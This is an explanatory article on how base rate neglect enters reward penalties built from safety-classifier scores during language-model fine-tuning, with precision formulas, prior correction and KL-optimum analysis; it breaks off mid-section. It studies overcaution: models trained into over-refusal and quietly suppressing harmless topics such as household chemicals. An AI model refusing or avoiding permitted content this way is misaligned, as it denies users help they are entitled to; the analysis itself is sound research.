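# Base rate neglect in reward penalties for rare prohibited content

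## What is base rate neglect, and how can it enter a training reward?

Base rate neglect is the tendency to judge a case by the evidence about that case alone and to ignore how common such cases are. It can enter the training of a language model through the reward. Suppose that one in ten thousand of a chat model's answers contains usable instructions for poisoning someone. To get rid of these answers, the developer fine-tunes the chat model with a reward that falls as a classifier's score rises. The classifier is a second model that reads an answer and estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely it is to contain such instructions. Although the classifier did well in its tests, if the answers it scores in training resemble the ones users get, 9,999 in every ten thousand are harmless, and small errors on those can outweigh a correct score on the remaining one. The penalty may then teach the chat model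 to avoid household chemicals or murder mysteries.

### The psychology

*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1980) defines the fallacy as people's tendency to ignore base rates in favour of information about the individual case, when they should combine the two. The classic example concerns a hit-and-run accident at night, in a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says that the cab was Green, and a court finds that this witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. The problem is to estimate the probability that the cab was Green. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Green ones green, but also 17 of the 85 Blue ones, so only 12 of the 29 cabs called green, or 41%, would be Green. Psychologists put essentially this problem to 147 people in three studies, and the median and most common answers were both 80%, according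 to Bar-Hillel's 1977 report of the same title.

As Bar-Hillel recounts, Meehl and Rosen (1955) described base rate neglect before it had that name. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, they warned that designers and users of diagnostic tests judge a test by its hit rate and forget how rare the condition is. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that some personality sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The two groups gave nearly the same average probability that the person in a sketch was an engineer, 50% and 55%. Without a sketch, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. Even when a sketch was written to give no clue to profession, the median answer was 50% in both groups.

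Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the most relevant item dominate. A witness's report is about the particular cab, so it seems more relevant than the makeup of the city's fleet. Psychologists have disputed how general the habit is; Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, asked whether it depends on how people represent the problem to themselves. People who study machine learning also neglect base rates. Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, gave 98 learners in introductory courses a question about a detector that never misses a photo of a lion, wrongly flags 5% of other photos, and runs on a collection in which one photo in a thousand shows a lion. About 2% of the flagged photos would show a lion. Given a list of options, 39% of the learners chose that answer and 32% chose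 95%.

### Reinforcement learning fine-tuning

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning changes those probabilities by trial and error. The developer's software takes prompts from a pool, has the model write one or more answers to each, and gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. It then updates the model's parameters so that answers with relatively high rewards become more probable and those with relatively low rewards less probable, and repeats this step with the next prompts. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt in its main runs, so each 300-step run produced 76,800 scored answers.

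In this basic setup, the reward is one number for the whole answer, with no indication of which sentence lowered it or why. If answers that touch on some subject lose a little reward more often than others, the update can make the model less likely to bring up that subject, whether or not it was harmful.

Most of the reward usually represents helpfulness. In the standard method, summarised in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), developers collect human judgements about which of several answers is better and train a reward model to give the preferred ones higher scores. They also keep the new model close to a reference model, normally the model from before reinforcement learning, by subtracting a term that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the reference model's. This distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Without the KL term, the model can collapse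 onto a single kind of high-scoring answer, or find answers that score well for unintended reasons. The term also partly protects harmless content, since a model that stops discussing a subject has moved away from its reference. The amount of protection depends on the size of the penalty for prohibited content relative to the weight of the KL term.

### Safety classifiers and penalties

A safety classifier reads a prompt, an answer or both, and returns a verdict on whether the text breaks a content policy. Many are themselves fine-tuned language models. Platforms mostly use them as filters, to block or review text after the fact. Using one in training means putting its score into the reward, and the plainest way to do that is subtraction:

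reward = helpfulness − weight × classifier score

With a weight of 2, an answer with a helpfulness of 0.8 and a classifier score of 0.9 gets a reward of −1.0. An equally helpful answer with a score of 0.02 gets 0.76. The second answer almost certainly contains no prohibited content, but its reward is still reduced by 0.04. This kind of penalty, which is proportional to the score, is a probability penalty. The alternative is a threshold penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount when the score passes a set value and nothing otherwise.

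Some rewards use a classifier's score for prohibited content, while others deduct a fixed amount when such content is detected. In an early example of the first form, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to estimate the probability that Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue model, had broken a given rule, such as the one against threatening statements. They added an average of the rule scores to a reward for answers that people preferred. The classifier's training data came from people asked to provoke Sparrow into breaking the rules, because the original model infrequently produced harmful language when nobody was trying to elicit it. Lee and colleagues use the score more directly: on harmful prompts, the whole reward is one minus the judge's probability of harm. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*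 (2025) also uses a moderation service's 0-to-1 harmfulness score as the basis of its reward for harmful prompts. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) uses fixed deductions, subtracting 2.0 for a detected hallucination and 3.0 for a clinically contraindicated recommendation.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different reward, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. It multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets nothing and a safe but useless one gets little. Multiplying the scores changes what the model gains from refusing, but a classifier mistake still lowers the reward for an innocent answer, which loses a tenth of its reward if its safety score is 0.9.

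### Four populations of text

The base rate, or prevalence, of prohibited content is the share of a population that is truly prohibited. A developer who builds a reward from a classifier deals with at least four populations, whose base rates can differ by orders of magnitude.

Harm tends to be rarest in live use. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They found self-harm content in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%, or roughly one in 2,500 and one in 6,000. These figures are old and cover only prompts. Prohibited answers are probably even rarer, at least from a model that declines most such requests.

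Nobody can train a good classifier on so few examples of prohibited content, so builders deliberately add more to the training set. Markov and colleagues found that 3.4% of randomly drawn samples received some undesired label, compared with about 40% of those that an earlier version of the classifier selected for labelling. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), safety-trained models so rarely write unsafe answers that Alibaba's Qwen team generated them with base models, which have had no safety training. The team also found that doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from an equal mix made the classifier more permissive, moving some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. Every score the classifier later gives therefore partly reflects how common unsafe examples were in its training set.

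Whoever assembles a test set chooses the prevalence of harm in it. Test sets are also small. Lee and colleagues set their judge's confidence threshold on 100 items from a public benchmark, WildGuardTest, and found that in the rest the judge flagged no harmless answer with confidence above that threshold. That is a good result, but they had only 4,324 offline test items in total. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in ten thousand could easily produce no false alarms on a test that size, yet in the poisoning example its false alarms would be about as common as the harm.

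The last population consists of the prompts used in fine-tuning and the model's answers to them. Developers often raise the prevalence again here. In Lee and colleagues' pool, for example, 40% of the prompts were harmful and another 30% borderline. But a model that refuses most harmful requests produces few prohibited answers even from a pool like this, and fewer as training succeeds, so the prevalence among sampled answers can fall during the run while the prompts stay the same. The penalty acts on these answers, so the prevalence of prohibited content among them affects how many of the penalised answers contain nothing prohibited. For a training penalty to misfire as in the opening example, the harm must be rare in the answers sampled during training as well as in live use, as it will be if the developer applies the penalty to ordinary prompts.

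### Where the neglect comes in

Base rate neglect here means applying a figure from one of these populations to another without adjusting it. Accuracy is one such figure. A classifier that flagged nothing would be correct on about 99.99% of the answers in the poisoning example, which is why Markov and colleagues did not rely on plain agreement rates when they audited their labels. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly prohibited, changes with prevalence even if the classifier does not change. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) connects this dependence to Bar-Hillel's fallacy in a neighbouring field, the automatic labelling of datasets. Methods in that field typically assume that a labelling rule's accuracy holds from one pool of data to the next, but this assumption failed in the paper's own data.

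Two other measures carry over better from one population to another. The true-positive rate is the share of prohibited answers that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent answers that it flags. Neither depends mathematically on prevalence, but the *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) points out with a medical example that they carry over only if the two populations are otherwise alike, for instance in age or stage of disease. Texts differ in comparable ways. Markov and colleagues found that OpenAI's live traffic was usually much longer than the texts in public datasets, and that classifiers trained on those datasets did poorly on it.

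Base rate neglect can enter a training reward through a score calibrated on a different population. A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequency, so that 20% of answers scored 0.2 are prohibited. This match holds only for a particular population. If a score of 0.2 was calibrated on a test set where half the answers were harmful, it overstates the risk in a population where one in ten thousand is, and a probability penalty based on it is too large.

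Base rate neglect can enter a reward without anyone making a conscious mistake. For example, one team enriches the training set with prohibited content because the classifier would otherwise learn little. A second team reports results on a standard benchmark. A third puts the classifier's score into a reward formula that has no term for prevalence, and the model is then optimised against that reward. Each step is sensible on its own. A developer may also know that most flagged answers are innocent and still penalise them because the harm is grave enough. That is a judgement about which errors are worse, and it may be good or bad, but it is not base rate neglect.

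### What the model can lose

Collateral suppression occurs when a penalty aimed at prohibited content makes innocent content less likely. An early version of Markov and colleagues' classifier rated the phrase "black women." on its own as hateful with high confidence. A chat model trained with that version's ratings as a penalty could have learned to mention black women less often. It would still have answered every question, and a user reading one answer at a time could not have noticed the change.

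Over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the developer's own policy allows, is easier to detect than collateral suppression. Researchers measure it by sending a model harmless prompts that look suspicious and counting the refusals. Lee and colleagues, for instance, used the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark and 1,319 from OR-Bench-Hard. Detecting collateral suppression requires comparing how often the trained model and its reference model produce some kind of innocent content.

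Base rate neglect and over-refusal overlap when a model refuses harmless questions about a subject that the classifier tends to flag. But over-refusal can also arise with a classifier that makes no mistakes. A refusal contains nothing prohibited, so a reward for safety alone gives it the maximum score. Glaese and colleagues remark that an agent that always replies "I can't answer that" is perfectly harmless but not very useful. A rise in refusals after safety training is therefore weak evidence of base rate neglect until we know whether the reward also measured helpfulness.

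## How often is a flagged answer harmful when the harm is rare?

If one answer in ten thousand is prohibited, a classifier that does very well in tests can be wrong about 99 of every 100 answers it flags. Among one million answers, 100 would be prohibited. A classifier with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 95 of them, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 permitted answers. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged answers would be prohibited, a precision of 0.94%.

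The same classifier has far higher precision on a balanced test set. If half of the million answers were prohibited, it would flag 475,000 of those and 5,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. Its error rates are the same on both sets, but the balanced set has one harmless answer for each prohibited one, while the realistic set has 9,999.

The general formula comes from the same counting. Write TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. Prohibited answers that the classifier flags make up prevalence × TPR of the whole population, and innocent answers that it flags make up (1 − prevalence) × FPR. Precision is the prohibited share of all flags:

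precision = (prevalence × TPR) / (prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

With the true-positive rate fixed at 95%, the formula gives these precisions:

| Prevalence of prohibited answers | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 48.7% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 8.7% | 48.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.94% | 8.7% |

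Once harm is rare, making it ten times rarer lowers precision about as much as making false positives ten times as common. Catching more of the harm barely raises precision. If the classifier in the example caught all 100 prohibited answers, its precision would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of its flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500.

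Precision can also fall during a training run, as the model learns to refuse harmful requests. Suppose that 40% of the prompts are harmful, as in Lee and colleagues' pool, and that the model at first gives a prohibited answer to half of them. Then 20% of all its answers are prohibited, and the example classifier's precision is 96%. Once the model gives a prohibited answer to only one harmful prompt in 100, precision is 28%, and at one in 1,000 it is below 4%. A developer who checks some flags early in the run and finds nearly all of them correct therefore learns little about the flags at the end.

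The same arithmetic applies on a larger scale when collecting text from the web. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, revisit an example in which a detector searches 100 billion documents for the 10,000 written in a rare language. It finds 9,900 of them, but even with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it also collects 10 million documents in other languages. Only about one in a thousand of the collected documents is in the rare language.

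### Correcting a score for a new prevalence

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of prohibited and innocent answers, and its scores are calibrated on this mix. The developer can then correct the scores for a population where one answer in ten thousand is prohibited.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for the corrected score. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived a version for any number of classes. With two classes, the correction is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

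corrected odds = score odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

The prior odds are the prevalence written as odds. The old prior odds are 1, because the training set was balanced, and the new prior odds are 1/9,999. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, so the corrected odds are 9/9,999, which is a probability of about 0.09%.

The formula works because, by Bayes' rule, calibrated odds are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely this text is among prohibited answers than among innocent ones. The correction replaces one prior with the other and doesn't change the likelihood ratio.

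After the correction, small differences near the top of the scale matter a great deal. A score of 0.99 becomes a probability of about 1%, 0.999 becomes about 9%, and 0.9999 becomes about 50%. If a classifier gives 0.999 to texts that deserve 0.99, hardly anyone would notice on a balanced test, but the corrected probability would be about nine times too high. Naive Bayes classifiers, a simple older type, can make this kind of error. Elkan notes that they tend to rank examples correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

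Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on 500 examples from each of two classes, then applied it to sets of 1,000 examples in which one class made up from 10% to 90% of the set. When that class made up 10%, the uncorrected network was right 90.1% of the time, and correcting its outputs with the true prevalence raised its accuracy to 94.0%.

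They also had a method for when the new prevalence is unknown. It corrects all the scores using a guess at the prevalence, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. This gave 93.6% accuracy, although it put the prevalence at 14.7% instead of 10%. That error of almost five percentage points did little damage there. If the true prevalence were 0.01%, an overestimate a hundredth of that size would make the harm look nearly six times as common as it is.

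Both derivations assume that only the proportions of the two classes change, and that each class contains the same mix of texts in both populations. Saerens and colleagues point out that this requires choosing training examples by class alone. Builders of safety classifiers often choose them in other ways, as Markov and colleagues did when they used an earlier classifier to pick texts for labelling.

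A classifier's false positive rate can be lower or higher on live answers than on its test set. Test sets often contain harmless texts that resemble prohibited ones, whereas most live answers are about ordinary topics such as recipes or spreadsheets. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless test texts may therefore flag far fewer live ones. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless live answers, precision in the one-million-answer example would be 49%. This is the best reason to doubt that a real classifier would do as badly as the example. But live text also contains things that nobody thought to include in the test set. Dent and colleagues list some that mislead language detectors, including emoji, badly converted PDFs and words typed with spaces between the letters.

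### One detector measured on three pools

Researchers can seldom check predicted precision against real data, because anyone who could tell which flagged items were false would hardly need the detector. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou found an exception in financial data. Their detector scanned the price of S&P 500 futures for sudden two-minute moves, in order to find the times at which US authorities had released economic news. Official records then showed which detections were real. They ran the detector on three pools of dates:

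| Dates scanned | Number of dates | Share with a real announcement | Detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 126 | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 200 | 82% | 122 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 18.3% |

Measured precision on the business days was 18.3%. The precision formula, using the prevalence and true-positive rate for those days, predicted 17.7%. Averaging the precision from the meetings and the first Fridays, which assumes that precision is a fixed property of the detector, would have predicted 95.5%.

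A programming mistake made the detector compare two-minute price moves with a scale meant for one-second moves, so in theory it would fire on 36% of occasions without an event. The Federal Reserve dates could not reveal this because they all had announcements, which made a false detection impossible. In a simulation where 2% of the occasions contained an event, the faulty detector had a precision of 5.3%, while a correctly scaled detector with the same nominal strictness had a precision of 88.2%.

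The formula is true by definition if all its rates come from the same pool. The comparison tests whether the theoretical false-positive rate held in practice, and it roughly did. By the paper's counts, the detector fired on 11 of the 36 first Fridays without an announcement (31%) and on about 35% of the business days without one. The true-positive rate varied more, from 90% on the Federal Reserve dates to 68% and 66% in the other pools, so a developer cannot assume that it will carry over from one pool to another.

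These results concern financial events and a single detector with an extremely high false-positive rate, so they do not indicate how far a safety classifier's precision would fall. But the same testing problem applies to safety classifiers, because a test set consisting mostly of prohibited answers gives very little information about false positives, even when they are very common.

### How rare are the harms?

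Developers have published some rates for rare problems in chatbot use, but they measure different things. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users and messages show signs of a mental-health emergency or of emotional reliance on the chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The table combines OpenAI's estimates with the rates for severe cases from the study summary by Anthropic, Claude's developer.

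| What the developer looked for | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a week | 0.07% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a week | 0.15% |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Users active in a week | 0.15% |
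| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Messages | 0.03% |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | Conversations | 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Conversations | 1 in 6,000 |

The rate of a harm can depend heavily on whether it is measured per user or per message. For example, possible psychosis or mania is seven times as common per weekly user as per message. A classifier that scores one answer at a time needs a rate per answer. Using the rate per user in the precision formula would overestimate the share of flagged answers that are harmful.

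Low rates can still involve many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the share showing possible signs of psychosis or mania was still 0.07%, that would be about 630,000 people a week.

OpenAI's figures count signs shown by users. Bad answers must be less common than these signs, because a careful reply to a suicidal person is not prohibited. On a deliberately difficult OpenAI test, 8% of its updated model's replies to people with possible psychosis, mania or similar problems fell short of the desired behaviour. If the model failed just as often on the 0.01% of real messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, about one reply in 125,000 would be a bad answer of this kind. With the error rates from the one-million-answer example, a classifier for such replies would have a precision of less than 0.1%.

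The Claude.ai figures come closer to measuring what the model did. A conversation counts as severe for distorted beliefs if, for instance, Claude confirmed a user's delusion or supplied fabricated information. But the figures still measure potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues also found evidence that users had taken on a distorted belief or acted on one in 0.048% of conversations. They found evidence of distorted actions, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it, in 0.018%. None of these rates converts directly into a rate per answer. In one group of severe cases, Claude spent 30 to 50 or more exchanges confirming users' beliefs that they were being persecuted. If long conversations like these contain many bad answers, the rate per answer could be higher than the rate per conversation.

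Prevalence also depends heavily on the subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. The same classifier could therefore have very different precision in fine-tuning on relationship advice than in fine-tuning on programming questions.

These published rates come from classifiers, so false positives affect them too. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can have a large effect on the numbers, and compares the problem to a highly accurate medical test that still flags more healthy people than sick ones. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. This is reassuring about the ratings in general, but it doesn't show how often the classifier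 rates a harmless conversation as severe. If it did so once in 1,300 conversations, that would produce the whole published rate for severe distortion of beliefs even if there were no real cases. Their 95% confidence interval for distorted actions, 0.016% to 0.021%, is narrow because the huge sample reduces chance variation, but sample size doesn't correct errors that the classifier makes at a steady rate.

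An analyst can try to subtract the expected false positives, using a standard method that Saerens and colleagues describe. In the one-million-answer example, the classifier flags 1.0094% of answers. An analyst who knows that the true-positive rate is 95% and the false-positive rate is exactly 1% can calculate the correct prevalence of one in ten thousand. But if the false-positive rate were really 1.01% and the analyst still assumed 1%, that error of about one part in a hundred would double the estimate to about two in ten thousand.

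### How many innocent answers does a test need?

Measuring a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand takes a very large number of innocent answers, because the tester has to count mistakes and they are rare. In a sample of 10,000 innocent answers, the classifier would make one mistake on average, with a 37% chance of making none and an 8% chance of making three or more. A tester could therefore report a perfect result, or a rate at least three times too high, for the same classifier.

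A test with no false positives puts only an upper limit on the false-positive rate. As a rule of thumb, if a classifier flags none of n innocent answers, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in ten thousand therefore takes about 30,000 innocent answers with no false positives. Estimating a rate of that size to within a fifth of its value takes about 100 false positives, which requires about a million innocent answers.

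By the same rule, even if all 4,324 of Lee and colleagues' offline items had been harmless and unflagged, the results could not have ruled out a false-positive rate of nearly seven in ten thousand. With a prevalence of one in ten thousand and a true-positive rate of 95%, precision would be about 12% at that false-positive rate, compared with 49% at a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand.

Tests of over-refusal have the same limitation. Anthropic reported that two of its Claude models refused 0.075% of harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm, and that two others refused 0%. If 0.075% represents a single refusal, the test had about 1,333 requests, and a model that refused none of them could still have a true refusal rate of about 0.2%.

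The answers in the sample must also be reasonably independent. Eight answers to the same prompt tend to share vocabulary, and whatever causes a false alarm on one may cause false alarms on the others. Thirty thousand answers to 3,750 prompts therefore give a less precise estimate of the false-positive rate than 30,000 answers to different prompts.

Measuring the false-positive rate takes mostly computing time, since people do not need to read every answer. If a developer draws a million live answers at random, nearly all of them are innocent, so reviewers can label just the flagged ones and count the mistakes. With a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand, the example would produce about 195 flags to read. Reviewers will not always agree, though: clinicians who rated replies in OpenAI's difficult mental-health conversations reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time. Agreement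 should be much better on ordinary answers, but the count of false positives depends partly on who labels the borderline ones.

Measuring the true-positive rate requires much more labelling, because the prohibited answers that the classifier missed are among the many it did not flag. In the one-million-answer example, five of the 989,906 unflagged answers are prohibited. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) studied this problem in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, which covers social media platforms that must report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation under EU law. They argue that platforms should report precision and the true-positive rate instead of overall accuracy. To reduce the labelling, they propose stratified sampling, in which the platform sorts posts into groups by classifier score, labels a sample from each group, and weights the results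 by group size. In their simulations, this method estimated the true-positive rate efficiently.

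## How does a penalty on classifier scores change what the model says?

When most flagged answers are innocent, a penalty on flags falls mostly on innocent answers. How much rarer those answers become depends on the size of the penalty, the strength of the KL term and the other answers the model could give to the same prompt. If training maximises reward minus a KL term and reaches its optimum, a known formula gives the new probability of every answer:

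new probability = reference probability × exp((helpfulness − weight × score) ÷ beta) ÷ Z

The reference probability is how likely the reference model is to give this answer to this prompt. The expression in the inner brackets is the reward from the first section. Beta is the weight of the KL term, so a small beta lets the model move further from its reference for the same gain in reward. exp(a) is about 2.718 raised to the power a. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1, and it differs from prompt to prompt.

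In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state the formula for any reward and credit it to earlier work. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory papers by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and says language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. The formula holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

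The proof rewrites the quantity that training maximises as beta × log Z, minus beta times the KL divergence between the new model and the distribution in the formula. Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the quantity is largest when the new model exactly matches the distribution in the formula. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this result as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence for or against each answer.

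### What happens to flagged answers

In the simplest case, flagged answers score 1, all others score 0, and all answers are equally helpful. If the weight is three times beta, the formula multiplies the probability of each flagged answer by exp(−3), or about 5%, before dividing by Z. As long as flagged answers are a small part of what the model might say to each prompt, Z has little effect, and each flagged answer becomes about 20 times rarer.

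In the one-million-answer example, the classifier flagged 95 prohibited answers and 9,999 innocent ones. The penalty removes about 90 of the prohibited answers and 9,500 of the innocent ones, and the model gives unflagged answers to those prompts instead. About 10 of the original 100 prohibited answers remain, including the five that the classifier missed. The penalty achieves its purpose, but it suppresses about 105 innocent answers for each prohibited one. A heavier weight removes more of both kinds, but no weight improves this ratio, because the penalty treats all flagged answers alike.

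Korbak and colleagues describe a target that works like a filter for a dialogue system that must never curse: texts with a curse get a probability of zero, and all other texts keep their relative probabilities. A developer who is unsure which answers are prohibited can aim for the same thing by multiplying each answer's probability by the chance that it is innocent. In the example, 99% of flagged answers are innocent, so each would keep 99% of its probability. Keeping only 5% would be correct if 95% of flagged answers were prohibited, which is close to this classifier's precision on a balanced test set. A developer who keeps only 5% because they assume flagged answers are nearly always prohibited has neglected the base rate.

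The penalty can remove a large share of the model's answers on one topic even when the total loss is small. The classifier flags 1% of innocent answers, and the penalty removes slightly less than that, so a developer who compares random samples from before and after training would probably see no difference. But if the false flags all fall on one topic that makes up 2% of traffic, such as household poisons, they cover 9,999 of its 20,000 answers, or about half.

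### Only differences within a prompt count

The penalty's effect on that topic depends on how the flags are distributed among prompts. Suppose users ask about household poisons and the classifier flags half of the possible answers to each question. The penalty then reduces the flagged share from 50% to 4.7%. The model still answers, but it nearly always gives an answer that the classifier doesn't flag, such as one that names no chemicals.

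Now suppose users ask for any short story, 2% of the reference model's stories involve a poisoning, and the classifier flags half of those. Poisonings then fall to about 1.1% of stories.

In a third arrangement, the classifier flags every reply to half of the questions about poisons and no replies to the other half. The number of false flags is the same as before, but the penalty doesn't change what the model says. Every reply to a given question loses the same amount of reward, and dividing by Z cancels the loss. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the optimal model unchanged.

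The same cancellation gives a simple rule for any two answers to one prompt, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use to study why training reduces variety:

log(new odds) = log(reference odds) + (difference in reward ÷ beta)

The odds here are the probability of the first answer divided by that of the second. A topic's average penalty is a poor guide to how training will change the model's replies on that topic. A developer also needs to know how the penalty varies among replies to the same prompt.

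### When every real answer is flagged

The third arrangement left out refusals. A model can nearly always refuse, and a refusal contains nothing for the classifier to flag.

Suppose a user asks a harmless question, the classifier scores every substantive answer 1 and every refusal 0, and the reference model refuses 1% of the time. If we ignore helpfulness for now, a penalty weight of three times beta multiplies the 99% of substantive answers by 0.05, which leaves 4.9%. The refusals stay at 1%, so the new total is 5.9%. When we divide by that total, refusals make up 17% of the replies. With a weight of six times beta, they make up 80%.

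The outcome depends strongly on how often the reference model already refuses:

| Refusals by the reference model | Weight = 3 × beta | Weight = 6 × beta | Weight = 10 × beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 98% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% | 96% |

According to GX-Chen and colleagues, a rarer answer becomes as likely as a more common one when its reward is higher by beta times the logarithm of the reference odds. If refusals start at 1% of replies, the odds against them are 99 to 1, so they reach half of all replies when the penalty weight is 4.6 times beta. If they start at 0.1%, the weight must be 6.9 times beta. A reference model that seldom refuses therefore has some protection against frequent refusals, but this protection grows only with the logarithm of the odds, and doubling the weight can overcome it.

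### How much helpfulness a refusal gives up

Most rewards also count helpfulness, and a refusal to a harmless question isn't helpful. Refusals become more common than they were in the reference model if they earn more reward than the substantive answers, which means:

weight × (score of the answer − score of the refusal) > helpfulness of the answer − helpfulness of the refusal

The left side is the penalty the model avoids by refusing, and the right side is the helpfulness it gives up. Refusals become the majority of replies only if the left side exceeds the right by enough to offset their low starting probability. If they start at 1%, the difference has to be 4.6 times beta.

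For example, let a substantive answer have a helpfulness of 0.8 and a refusal 0.1, with a weight of 2 and a beta of 0.1. The refusal scores 0 and starts at 1%:

| Score of every substantive answer | Reward for answering | Reward for refusing | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05% |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 17% |
| 0.65 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 80% |
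| 0.90 | −1.00 | 0.10 | 99.8% |

At a classifier score of 0.20, training makes refusals rarer, even though every real answer is still penalised. As the score rises from 0.50 to 0.65, refusals go from being a nuisance to being the model's usual reply.

A score calibrated on the wrong population can make the model refuse far too often. With an uncorrected score of 0.90 in the reward, the model refuses 99.8% of the time. If one answer in ten thousand is prohibited, the correction from the previous section lowers that score to about 0.0009. The penalty is then 0.002, and the model refuses about once in 100,000 replies.

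The condition also separates the effect of rarity from that of rewarding safety alone. Neglecting the base rate inflates the left side. Leaving helpfulness out of the reward sets the right side to zero, so any difference in score favours refusal. But if the classifier makes no mistakes, a reward for safety alone does not by itself make the model refuse a harmless question. The classifier scores the refusal and all the innocent answers 0, so the formula predicts no change. Any over-refusal on that question would have to spread from other prompts.

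Beta determines how sharp the switch is. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, cite 0.04 as the default in a popular training library. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common and calculate that, at this value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer about 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as another that started out equally probable. At such settings the reference model offers almost no protection at the optimum, and the reply with the highest reward takes nearly all the probability.

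That reply need not be a refusal. Yuan and colleagues reward indirect help, such as safe alternatives without operational detail, so their model has a better alternative to refusing when a full answer would lose reward. Suppose the example also includes a vague answer, with a helpfulness of 0.5, a score of 0.1 and a reference probability of 10%, while the full answer scores 0.5 and starts at 89%. After training, the model gives the vague answer 93% of the time and the full one less than 6%, while refusals rise only from 1% to 1.3%. This is a good result if the classifier was right about the full answer, but if that answer was harmless, users have lost it, and a test that counts refusals would miss nearly all of the loss.

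### Where real training departs from the formula

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach the target. Base rate neglect is an error in the target, so longer or better training brings the model closer to the wrong behaviour. But real training runs fall short of the target in several ways, which affect innocent and prohibited answers differently.

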